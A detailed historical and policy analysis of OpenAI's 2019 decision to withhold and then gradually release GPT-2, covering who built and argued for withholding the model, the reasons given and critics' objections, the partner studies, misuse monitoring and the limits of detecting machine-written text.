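# Who made OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 staged-release decision, and why

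## Who built GPT-2 and who took part in the decision to withhold it

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore write text. OpenAI, an artificial-intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 in the blog post *Better language models and their implications* (2019). In the post, OpenAI declined to release the model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and offered researchers a much smaller version to experiment with. Over the next nine months OpenAI published the model in four sizes, smallest first, and from May it called this procedure staged release.

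Accounts of the episode tend to conflate the people who built GPT-2, the people who argued for withholding it and whoever had the authority to decide. Some people did more than one of these things, but doing one is poor evidence of having done another. The builders are easy to name, the advocates are harder to name, and there is little evidence about who had the authority to decide.

### What GPT-2 was and what OpenAI kept back

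GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of GPT, which OpenAI had released in 2018. Both models learned from a single exercise. Given a text cut into pieces s₁ to sₙ, the program estimates the probability of each piece from the pieces before it, and the probability of the whole text is the product of those estimates:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute its estimates, so that it assigns a higher probability to real text. To write, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats.

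Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from posts on the forum site Reddit, according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, their technical paper on the model. They used only posts with at least three "karma", or net approving votes, which they took as a sign that somebody had found the link interesting or at least funny. After they removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, slightly over 8 million documents remained, about 40 gigabytes of text.

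They trained four models on it, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and in the paper only the largest bears the name GPT-2. (In August, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, gave the smaller three as 124, 355 and 774 million. The models are the same.)

The largest GPT-2 model beat the previous best results on seven of eight standard language-modelling datasets without being trained on them. One of these, LAMBADA, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when doing so requires following the wider context. GPT-2 got 63% right, compared with the previous record of 59% and a human score above 95%. It could also answer questions about a document, summarise and translate a little, but much less well than specialised systems.

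GPT-2's prose startled people. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model invented a species name and a biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who sounded plausible for the setting. But it was unreliable. OpenAI reported that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and that the model could do badly on technical subjects. It repeated itself, changed topic abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

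Along with the paper, OpenAI published the smallest model and the code for generating text from it. It kept back the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger models. Anyone who has a model's weights, the file of its learned parameters, can run the model privately or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts. Without the weights, an outsider who wanted an equivalent model had to gather similar web pages, write the training code and pay for the computing. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, estimates the computing cost at 25,000 to 50,000 dollars. Because OpenAI had published the method, withholding the rest mostly added time and expense for anyone trying to reproduce the result, and OpenAI acknowledged the same day that some researchers could do so.

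### The builders

The GPT-2 paper has six authors, all at OpenAI: Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Rewon Child, David Luan, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever. It lists Radford and Wu as equal contributors, and separately Amodei and Sutskever. Shevlane explains that in this field the first author is often a junior researcher who did most of the labour, and the last a senior one who supervised. The paper does not say who did what, but this custom suggests that Radford and Wu did the largest share of the work, Child and Luan contributed to it, and Amodei and Sutskever oversaw it.

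Erin Neil, in *The New Yorker*, describes Radford as a young OpenAI engineer who in 2017 began experimenting with the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers had just invented. He trained one on seven thousand unpublished books, which began the line of GPT models. He is the paper's contact author. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. Amodei was research director, and Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* still gave him that title in 2020.

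The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book *Empire of AI* (2025) that Amodei wanted a stronger language model because of safety research. She writes that in 2017 one of his teams began exploring a way to train AI systems on human preferences. A person compares two short stretches of a system's behaviour and picks the better one, and the system learns to produce more of what people pick. The team started by teaching a simulated figure to do backflips.

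Amodei wanted to try the method on something more relevant to human values than backflips. Language was the obvious candidate, but GPT was too limited. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted people to be able to give the model feedback, and that it had to be "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". So he and Radford began working together. Radford collected a bigger and more varied dataset, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained progressively larger models.

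At least one of the people who signed the case for caution had therefore earlier pushed for a more capable model, for safety reasons. The two positions were largely compatible, because OpenAI could run experiments with human feedback on a strong internal model without publishing its weights.

A second line of research was behind GPT-2. In *Import AI 375*, a June 2024 retrospective in his newsletter, Jack Clark recalls that colleagues were already studying how performance improves as models grow, work that later became known as scaling laws. He writes that when they looked at GPT-2, they also saw the successors that anyone could build by making it larger. That helps explain why people at OpenAI took a model with such obvious faults so seriously.

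### The people who argued for holding it back

Seven people signed the February post: Radford, Wu, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Clark, Brundage and Sutskever. Four of them had written the paper. The other three were Clark, whom MIT Technology Review described that August as OpenAI's policy director; Miles Brundage, a research scientist on the policy team; and Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and a manager at the laboratory.

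Signing the blog post is weak evidence that someone advocated withholding GPT-2. Radford and Wu may have signed mainly because the post announced their model, and readers can't tell from the byline who pressed for withholding it and who went along with the decision.

Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI* credits Brundage with helping to devise the release strategy, and Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that he was closely involved in the discussions about it. He had already considered the problem as first author of a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, written with academics and other OpenAI staff, which raised the question of whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings. One of his co-authors, an OpenAI member whom Shevlane does not name, told Shevlane that on publication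 norms "talk is cheap" and that acting on them was harder.

Most of the evidence for Clark's involvement is his own testimony, which is credible here because it doesn't flatter him. In the 2024 retrospective he writes that "we did an experiment" and that he is reckoning with "my own role in all of this". He also defended the decision in public within a day. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* reproduces a 15 February message in which he told critics that part of the idea was to have the conversation and find better approaches.

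Much less is on record about Sutskever, Radford, Wu and Daniela Amodei. Solaiman and colleagues cite a conference talk by Sutskever and a guest lecture by Radford among the occasions on which OpenAI discussed GPT-2 and its approach to releasing it. These talks do not show that either of them set the release policy.

The February post also thanks eleven people for comments on drafts. They include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, and Tasha McCauley, a member of its board. Several others worked elsewhere, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, the law professor Ryan Calo and the language researcher Sam Bowman. So the drafts circulated well beyond the seven signatories before publication. It is unknown whether these readers commented on the policy or only on the wording.

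The list of names changed in May, when OpenAI added an update to the post and released the second-smallest model. Both Amodeis and Sutskever were no longer on it. Brundage moved from sixth place to first, and the new names were Luan, David Lansky, Danny Hernandez and Amanda Askell, who worked on policy with Brundage and Clark. The list changed again in the August report. The table gives each person's place in each list.

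| | GPT-2 paper | February post | May update | August report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alec Radford | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Jeffrey Wu | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Rewon Child | 3 | thanked | – | – |
| David Luan | 4 | thanked | 8 | – |
| Dario Amodei | 5 | 3 | – | – |
| Ilya Sutskever | 6 | 7 | – | – |
| Daniela Amodei | – | 4 | – | – |
| Jack Clark | – | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Miles Brundage | – | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Amanda Askell | – | – | 5 | 4 |
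| Irene Solaiman | – | – | – | 1 |

The author order has a stated meaning, descending contribution, only in the August report, so the shifts between February and May may mean less than they seem to. They still look like a handover from the research leadership, who signed the original announcement, to the policy staff, who were doing most of the writing by summer, while Radford and Wu stayed on.

The available evidence does not support crediting Irene Solaiman with the original decision to withhold GPT-2. Readers could assume she helped make it because she led the August report, which explains the decision and was the longest account of the release up to that date. But she did not sign the February post or the May update, and the February acknowledgments do not mention her. She may have taken part in conversations that were not recorded.

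### Who had the final say

Shevlane gives the most detailed account of how the decision came about, but he doesn't identify who made it. His main source is a senior member of OpenAI, whom he gives the pseudonym Cameron. According to Cameron, almost all release decisions at OpenAI, including the one on GPT-2, began with many people in the organisation playing with what it had just built. Staff tried out versions of GPT-2 during 2018, and some told Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections that November.

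The model improved as training went on. Around December or January, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, then posted samples to the internal chat with notes on how many attempts each had taken. Colleagues grew much more alarmed. In late January, Google researchers published a post about a related model and mentioned long, realistic articles as an exciting application. This convinced Cameron and others that OpenAI should speak first, and the announcement followed about two weeks later.

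This testimony is valuable for showing how the worry spread through the organisation, and it makes it less likely that one executive imposed the policy. But it comes mainly from one witness recalling events a year or more later, and Cameron's "we" includes everyone from the people posting samples to the people who could have overruled them.

Later accounts give Dario Amodei the largest individual role. *The Economist* wrote in April 2026 that he insisted the world needed time to prepare. That is plausible, since he signed the post and had a background in safety research, and as a research director he would have had some influence. But the statement came seven years after the event, when he was running a rival company. It also describes pressure rather than authority, since a person who has to insist is usually talking to someone who can refuse.

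There is no direct evidence that Sam Altman approved withholding GPT-2, though he is the natural candidate. He was a co-founder, but he became full-time chief executive only in March 2019, the month after the announcement, and his name appears in neither the byline nor the acknowledgments of the February post. The closest evidence concerns the next model. Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that building something larger threatened to worsen the dangers OpenAI had warned about with GPT-2. According to Hao, Amodei argued that the laboratory should still build it as fast as possible but not release it immediately, and Altman agreed. Amodei may also have proposed withholding GPT-2 in February, with Altman's agreement, but the later argument was mainly about how fast to build and doesn't establish who approved the earlier decision.

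Brockman's role is slightly better documented, but the evidence is no more conclusive. Seabrook (2019), in *The Next Word*, identifies him as chief technology officer. The acknowledgments show that Brockman and McCauley both read a draft, so both knew of the plan and could have objected. One director's comments on a draft are not a board vote, and there is no evidence here that the board held one.

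Who had the final say is not established. OpenAI wrote of "this decision" and of "we" without naming anyone as responsible. Neither Clark's retrospective nor the OpenAI staff whom Shevlane quotes on the lead-up to the release identify the person or group that made the decision.

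## The reasons OpenAI gave and the objections to each

OpenAI never set out its case as a formal argument. It gave its reasons in different parts of the February post, and the people involved filled in some of them in interviews. Put in order, they come to five claims:

1. Models like GPT-2 make fake news, impersonation, online abuse and spam cheaper to produce.
2. The danger grows with the size of the model, so OpenAI could safely release a small version.
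3. Withholding the large version slows down anyone who wants an equivalent.
4. Other people can use that time to prepare.
5. Even if GPT-2 turns out to be harmless, holding it back starts a norm that the field will need for more dangerous systems.

The case against releasing GPT-2 itself depends on all of the first four claims. If a small model is as dangerous as a large one, or if nobody uses the extra time, the delay achieves very little. The claim about norms doesn't depend on those four, so someone who thought GPT-2 was too weak to be dangerous could still accept it.

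### Cheaper deception

OpenAI's February post listed four misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). People were already doing all of these, so the worry was mostly that GPT-2 would make them cheaper. Brundage made this point on announcement day in an interview he, Clark and Askell gave to the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. He was impressed that GPT-2 wrote coherent samples and that it did so at "a superhuman rate and scale". He added that such a system is easy to copy once trained.

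Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, gave the most concrete version of the worry in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He was mainly concerned about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. His example was the mass of fake comments supporting the US Federal Communications Commission's decision to end net neutrality. Readers could spot them because they followed almost the same format. Writing varied comments by hand is slow and expensive, but a language model could produce them cheaply. Zelikman thought GPT-2's lapses in consistency mattered little here, since a fake news story only has to repeat roughly what its headline claims.

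Zelikman was answering *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an open letter in the same online magazine, The Gradient, by Hugh Zhang, one of its editors. Zhang thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. He argued that it had picked its best samples and that a prompt about English-speaking unicorns could hide a lot of nonsense in the continuation. The unicorns seem to have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. Zhang concluded that nobody could directly misuse text of this quality. But part of his criticism relied on a link to the wrong page of unselected outputs. After Radford pointed this out, Zhang added a correction conceding that the correct outputs were much closer to the selected stories.

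In his better argument, which doesn't depend on quality, Zhang separates destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about Photoshop protects people in a way that knowing about a bomb doesn't, because it makes them harder to fool. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. If machine-written text works the same way, the best protection is to make people familiar with it, and withholding the model makes that harder.

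Zelikman replied that people mostly use pictures to support something they have already put into words, so losing trust in words would be worse than losing trust in pictures. He disliked the available remedies. If websites verified every user, people would lose their anonymity, and if people listened only to those they already trusted, that would formalise echo chambers. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks public scepticism does no harm, but it doesn't show that withholding one model would prevent the harm.

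Packt reported a more practical objection from AI Village, a group of security researchers. Platforms can catch bots by when and where they log in and whether they scroll through posts, and better prose doesn't change that behavior. Better prose probably helps more with spear phishing, where an attacker needs only a few convincing messages to one chosen victim.

Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, judged that everything on OpenAI's list had since happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. He also thought the harm had so far been smaller than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use was probably one that OpenAI hadn't listed, the mass production of low-grade content to make money online.

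Clark blames the mistake partly on a habit of asking what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the technology. Very few groups were that skilled, and large-scale misuse came only with tools as simple as ChatGPT. He also concedes that OpenAI ran too few experiments. It compared synthetic news articles with real ones but ran no experiment to support its warning about impersonation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had already complained in February 2019 that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks and nothing resembling a rigorous assessment.

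On 8 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, which mixed ChatGPT with traditional tactics (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, October 2026). By OpenAI's account, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know its purpose. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators posed as seven invented journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian campaign's AI-written social media comments appeared to attract little attention.

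OpenAI's 2019 list of possible misuses included impersonation, misleading articles and faked posts. But the AI-written comments, which come closest to what Zelikman feared, apparently went largely unnoticed, and the claims that drew denials came from operators who had also set up a front organisation. This evidence is incomplete because OpenAI can see what people do on its own service but not what they do with models they have downloaded.

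### Danger and model size

Publishing the smallest model while withholding the largest made sense only if larger models were more dangerous. There was good evidence that larger models performed better. Zelikman cited GPT-2's perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts a passage's last word. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model's prediction is split between. GPT-2 scored 8.6, compared with the previous record of 99 and human scores between 1 and 2. Zelikman also noted that performance didn't seem to be levelling off as the models grew.

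Many language researchers were unimpressed, because GPT-2 was a bigger version of an existing kind of model. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning academic, argued on his blog that the work was good but mainstream, and that any of tens of strong laboratories might produce something similar within a month or two, so he couldn't see what OpenAI achieved by withholding the model. Zhang added that OpenAI hadn't shown GPT-2 to be better than openly available models such as Google's BERT.

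Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind these models and thought this reaction missed the point. Howard (2019) agreed in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that there was no real algorithmic leap, but argued that in the history of technology the hard part is usually showing that something is possible. He added that every layperson he had spoken to was amazed.

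That answers the claim that GPT-2 was nothing special, but it doesn't settle whether the model's size made it dangerous. In its May update, OpenAI judged the risk from the 345-million-parameter model to be higher than that from the smallest model and "substantially lower" than that from the largest. It listed the factors it had considered, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, but gave no estimate of any of these risks. How much size matters also depends on the misuse. A long fake article needs a model that can stay on topic, while a two-line comment doesn't. Zelikman's example of astroturfing therefore counts somewhat against the policy he was defending, since a smaller model might be nearly good enough for it.

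OpenAI's representatives retreated somewhat on this point. According to The Next Web, they explained that they hadn't known GPT-2 was dangerous but had been unsure it was safe, and that they were more concerned about text generators in general. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* still argued that the problems of large models would grow over time. The argument is easier to defend as a forecast about later models than as a description of what GPT-2 had been shown to do.

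### Who the delay affected

OpenAI conceded from the start that others could reproduce GPT-2. It claimed only that its strategy limited the number of organisations that could do so at first. Howard estimated what reproducing the model would cost. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so he assumed 80 processors for a month. A server with eight processors rented for $7.34 an hour, or around $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost about $50,000. Trial and error might double that. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy its own equipment for around $20,000.

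Howard expected at least a couple of months to pass before anyone succeeded. He thought the most serious threat was a foreign power with an existing disinformation campaign, which $100,000 wouldn't stop, though it would stop small organisations. Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine-learning research, said much the same on a live panel with Askell and Brundage, published as TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* quotes her calling the approach counterproductive. She said it hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who had the least computing power, and did little to stop malicious groups from copying the work.

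Even Zelikman admitted that the governments and large corporations with the most to gain from such a model could build their own. He expected somebody to put an equivalent model online within a few months.

The remaining part of OpenAI's claim is about people with bad intentions and few resources. Clark later observed that misuse began only once simple tools were available. This gives the claim some support, because it suggests that small obstacles deter people. But it also suggests that publishing the weights in February would have done limited harm, since running and adapting them still took skill.

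Clark now suspects that the policy backfired because the partial release annoyed people into building comparable models. He thinks there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had simply released GPT-2, though this is hard to test. He also estimates that a model that cost perhaps $100,000 to train in 2019 would have cost around $500 in 2024, and concludes that nobody can control a technology whose price falls that fast. That is a strong argument against permanent secrecy, but OpenAI had only claimed to be gaining some time.

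Withholding the weights also made it harder for other researchers to verify OpenAI's results and build on them. Zhang argued that researchers need to be able to check extraordinary claims. OpenAI's reputation, which might lead readers to trust it, rested on earlier work that they could inspect. EFF pointed to BERT, which Google had released in full less than six months earlier and which had already led to a great deal of further research.

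Some people at OpenAI shared this concern. Nick Cammarata, a researcher there whom Zelikman quotes, was sad about the tinkerers who could have built applications on GPT-2, although he thought OpenAI had acted responsibly. On the panel, Askell and Brundage said OpenAI had considered giving access to vetted researchers or industry partners. It began doing so in May, which helped the partners it chose, but most of the students Anandkumar had in mind still lacked that access.

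### Time to prepare

Howard argued for a delay by comparison with computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program is expected to help people prepare before publishing the details. An attack without such warning, called a "zero-day", can do enormous damage, and Howard didn't want AI researchers to treat zero-days as normal. People who worked on language models had been warning about misuse for some time, but he thought others rarely took the problem seriously until they could see it.

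OpenAI had used the same comparison to computer security when it called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In security, a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw so that the vendor can repair it before everyone learns about it. EFF thought the comparison was useless because no vendor could repair society's vulnerability to fake text. OpenAI had also set no date for a full release and had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. EFF expected the danger to increase in the meantime, as powerful institutions reproduced the model while the public still didn't understand it.

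Howard also saw this problem. The only practical defence he could think of was to use the same tools to identify disinformation and push back against it, and he thought this would work best with many people taking part. He ended his post undecided, because releasing the model would bring malicious use sooner but withholding it would leave fewer defences.

The two Gradient essays disagree less about delay than their titles suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for a particularly dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a date. Zelikman would have preferred a delay of some months if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would deal with the implications in that time. He didn't believe they would, and thought an open-ended refusal would put more pressure on them.

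OpenAI addressed part of the objection in May by publishing a dataset of outputs from all four sizes of GPT-2, with about 250,000 samples for each model and setting, so that outsiders without the weights could study how to detect machine-written text. The move to staged release also made it clearer that OpenAI meant to publish larger models eventually, though it didn't commit to a date. In August it planned to release the largest model "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind.

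### A norm for later systems

OpenAI had predicted in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In the February post it described GPT-2 as possibly an early case of this. It was "not sure" that it had made the right decision, but it believed that AI researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish, as biotechnology and cybersecurity already did.

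In the 80,000 Hours interview, Brundage said that researchers had held back results, models and code before. OpenAI's decision was new, he said, because OpenAI held back explicitly over possible misuse and explained this openly to start a debate. He said OpenAI was trying to make this an explicit norm at AI laboratories.

Clark compared OpenAI to a lawn mower maker that knows its product sometimes drips oil on the lawn. Most manufacturers, he said, wouldn't open their press campaign with the leak. OpenAI had opened with the risks because it knew journalists thought AI risks got too little coverage, and it wanted to find out whether raising them would produce a better discussion. Askell stressed that OpenAI was being honest about its discomfort with releasing the model, which let even people who disagreed see roughly how it had reached its decision.

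Zelikman found this part of the case the most persuasive. He called GPT-2 "a good toy example" with real but limited consequences, and thought it was better to argue about norms early than to wait for a system that could do serious damage.

The discussion that followed was mostly about OpenAI's behaviour. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, and according to EFF a small number of them had access to the full model. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that no researcher he knew of had seen it. The Guardian told readers to brace for "the robot apocalypse", and Ruder's language research newsletter, *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*, quotes another headline about a text generator "Too Dangerous to Make Public". MIT Technology Review's same-day report was headlined *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news*.

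François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the announcement a publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Lipton thought both sides might be partly right, because OpenAI's staff could be sincerely worried and OpenAI also had a record of using its blog to win outsized attention for immature work.

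Clark's lawn mower remark shows that OpenAI did seek publicity, specifically for the risk. It is harder to know whether OpenAI also wanted the prestige of owning something dangerous, because both motives would have produced much the same press campaign. Letting journalists see the model before researchers was a mistake on OpenAI's own terms, because it needed researchers to adopt the norm.

Others objected that a laboratory called OpenAI was closing its work. One Twitter user told Clark that it might as well rename itself "AIGatekeeper". EFF raised a more serious objection, that if a respected non-profit withholds a model and cites safety, a company can more easily do the same for profit. Private laboratories already have commercial reasons to withhold their data and code, and the main pressure on them to publish is social. OpenAI answered that it gave its reasons openly, but outsiders who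 cannot examine a model have no good way to check such reasons. EFF therefore wanted OpenAI to consult a broader group of experts before making such decisions.

The norm won some support. One person who tried to replicate GPT-2 trained a model of the same size but decided not to publish it, explaining in *Addendum* that a release would undermine the message. By October, CNAS, a Washington think tank, had taken up the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019).

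### The 2025 dispute about motive

Six years after the announcement, OpenAI gave a different explanation for its caution. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI wrote was its approach to GPT-2. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems.

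Nolan reported in March 2025 that Brundage, who had left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. In a post on X, Brundage said that no part of the GPT-2 release had been based on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

OpenAI seems to have adjusted its wording. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version that calls the caution "disproportionate" and says OpenAI "didn't release the model". The other version calls the caution "outsized" and says OpenAI "initially" didn't release the model. The word "initially" matters because OpenAI eventually published the whole model. Neither change affects the claim about motive.

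The February 2019 text mostly supports Brundage. In it, OpenAI did not mention AGI or a sudden jump. It described ordinary harms, such as spam and disinformation, and wrote that its concerns "may grow over time", which is closer to a gradual view. On the day of the announcement, Brundage also told 80,000 Hours that it was overconfident to think AI would be no big deal until it suddenly became a huge one, and that the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world".

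OpenAI's account is right that the decision was partly practice for more powerful systems, as the passages on the Charter and on publication norms show. But practice makes sense whether progress is sudden or gradual, and arguably more sense if it is gradual, because lessons from one model are then more likely to apply to the next. The people defending the decision in 2019 also didn't describe their caution as out of proportion. Askell and Brundage said on the February panel that they weren't highly confident GPT-2 would do more good than harm.

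"None of it" may still be too strong. Brundage can speak only for himself and the discussions he took part in. Some of his colleagues may have expected a sudden jump, but OpenAI did not include that expectation in its published reasons.

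## How the staged release ran and what its evidence showed

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, it published no timetable for releasing the rest. In May it adopted staged release, leaving time between models for people to study each one and the effects of publishing it. By November OpenAI was calling this its original plan, but the February post contains no such plan. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described the May announcement as a revision of OpenAI's stance, which fits the record better.

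The model came out in four steps. File dates in OpenAI's *gpt-2* code repository supply the exact days for the last three.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The technical paper and code for generating text |
| 3 May | 355 million | A large set of outputs from all four models, part of the training data and a first analysis of detection |
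| 20 August | 774 million | The first version of its report on the release, and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

These are the corrected parameter counts. In notes to the repository, OpenAI put the lower figures it had first announced down to an error.

In May OpenAI also listed what it had weighed before releasing the second model. It had considered how easy each model was to use, how much human help the writing needed, and how soon others might build and publish an equivalent. It had looked for signs of actual use and asked experts to infer what it couldn't observe. It had also considered the demand for beneficial uses, advice from outsiders, and demonstrations such as a version of GPT-2 that wrote Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating.

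OpenAI attached no thresholds to these factors, so nobody could tell from the list when the next model would appear. It was more specific about replication, which it believed many groups could already achieve for the 355-million-parameter model. So as early as May, part of the case for releasing a model was that withholding it no longer prevented many others from having the same capability.

### The report and the research partners

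The fullest account of the experiment is the report by Solaiman and colleagues, which had eight authors in August and fifteen in November. Five of the seven added in November were outside researchers who had studied GPT-2 in partnership with OpenAI. The report is an assessment by people who took part in the experiment, so its favourable view of staged release warrants some caution.

OpenAI had begun sharing the two larger models privately in May. In August it named four research partners, all with access to the 774-million model and the unreleased full-size one:

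- Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to disinformation written by language models.
- The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, extremism and counterterrorism studied how extremists could misuse GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias in the model's text.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still work after someone fine-tunes the model on a specialised set of texts.

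The partners worked under a non-commercial agreement, which Solaiman and colleagues summarise. A partner could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on. It had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and it needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.

That gave OpenAI considerable power over research into its own product, even with the restriction to safety, because OpenAI also judged what counted as unsafe. It doesn't seem to have used this power to suppress bad news, since Cornell and Middlebury both published results that made GPT-2 look more dangerous. But the arrangement only partly addressed the complaint that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's claims, because OpenAI chose which outsiders could.

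### Whether people believed the text, and whether anyone misused it

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell research. In their first study, which *Foreign Affairs* published in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said in a footnote that a person had generated the samples and periodically selected some to show to readers, to imitate a disinformation operation. The 72% therefore measures what a person and a model can do together, and doesn't show how convincing the model's unselected output would be.

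In the survey that OpenAI cited in November, 200 respondents per model rated the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the 1.5-billion model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and OpenAI wrote that such a small increase made it "more inclined" to release the largest model.

This is a reasonable inference, but the survey was too small to show that the two models were equally convincing. If individual ratings typically varied by about 2 points around the average, the standard error of the difference with 200 people per model would be about 0.2, so the survey could easily miss a real gap of 0.19. Respondents also rated how credible a text was, which doesn't measure whether it changed their minds or whether a propagandist would find it worth using. The larger gap, 0.65, lies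 between the 355-million and 774-million models, so on this measure OpenAI had already taken the riskier step when it released the 774-million model in August.

The Middlebury researchers found that models fine-tuned on extremist material could produce synthetic propaganda for several ideologies. OpenAI monitored public online forums to find out whether anyone was actually attempting misuse.

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of potential misusers: people with few skills and resources, people able to build a malicious product, and well-funded groups, such as those working for states. On the forums they found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, mostly with little understanding of the technology, but no working tools or large-scale misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May. They attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, so OpenAI's warning may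 have briefly interested some of the people it was worried about.

Forum monitoring works best on amateurs, who discuss their plans in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state actors are much harder to observe. Critics in February had expected those actors to build their own model anyway. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", a fair description of what it had found. It had also seen good uses, including a code-completion program and grammar-correction tools.

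### Why a 95% accurate detector was not enough

If platforms could reliably recognise machine-written text, publishing GPT-2 would matter much less. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. The methods it had tested reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s percent, and did worse on text from fine-tuned versions of the model.

A detector that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags, because most posts on a platform come from people. If 1% of a million posts are synthetic and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds, it correctly flags 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 human posts, which is 49,500. Only 9,500 of its 59,000 flags, about 16%, are correct.

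In general, if a share p of posts is synthetic and the detector has accuracy a on both kinds, then

share of flags that are correct = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would flag 9,990 synthetic posts and 990 human ones, so about 91% of its flags would be correct. If only one post in a thousand were synthetic, though, half the flags would be wrong. A platform could tune the detector to flag fewer human posts, but it would then miss more synthetic ones.

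The detector OpenAI released in November caught about 95% of the largest model's text. OpenAI judged this rate too low for the detector to be used alone and recommended combining it with human judgement, public education and metadata (information about a post other than its words). Larger models' text was also harder to detect. Solaiman and colleagues report that a simple word-frequency classifier identified unrestricted samples from the smallest model with 88% accuracy, but those from the largest with only 74%.

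Detection also gave critics an argument for publishing the weights. In the spring of 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI revealed Grover, a news-writing model of the same kind as GPT-2. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that the best other detectors could tell Grover's articles from human ones with 73% accuracy, given a moderate amount of training data. A detector built from Grover reached 92%. They concluded that researchers should release strong text generators because they are the best defence.

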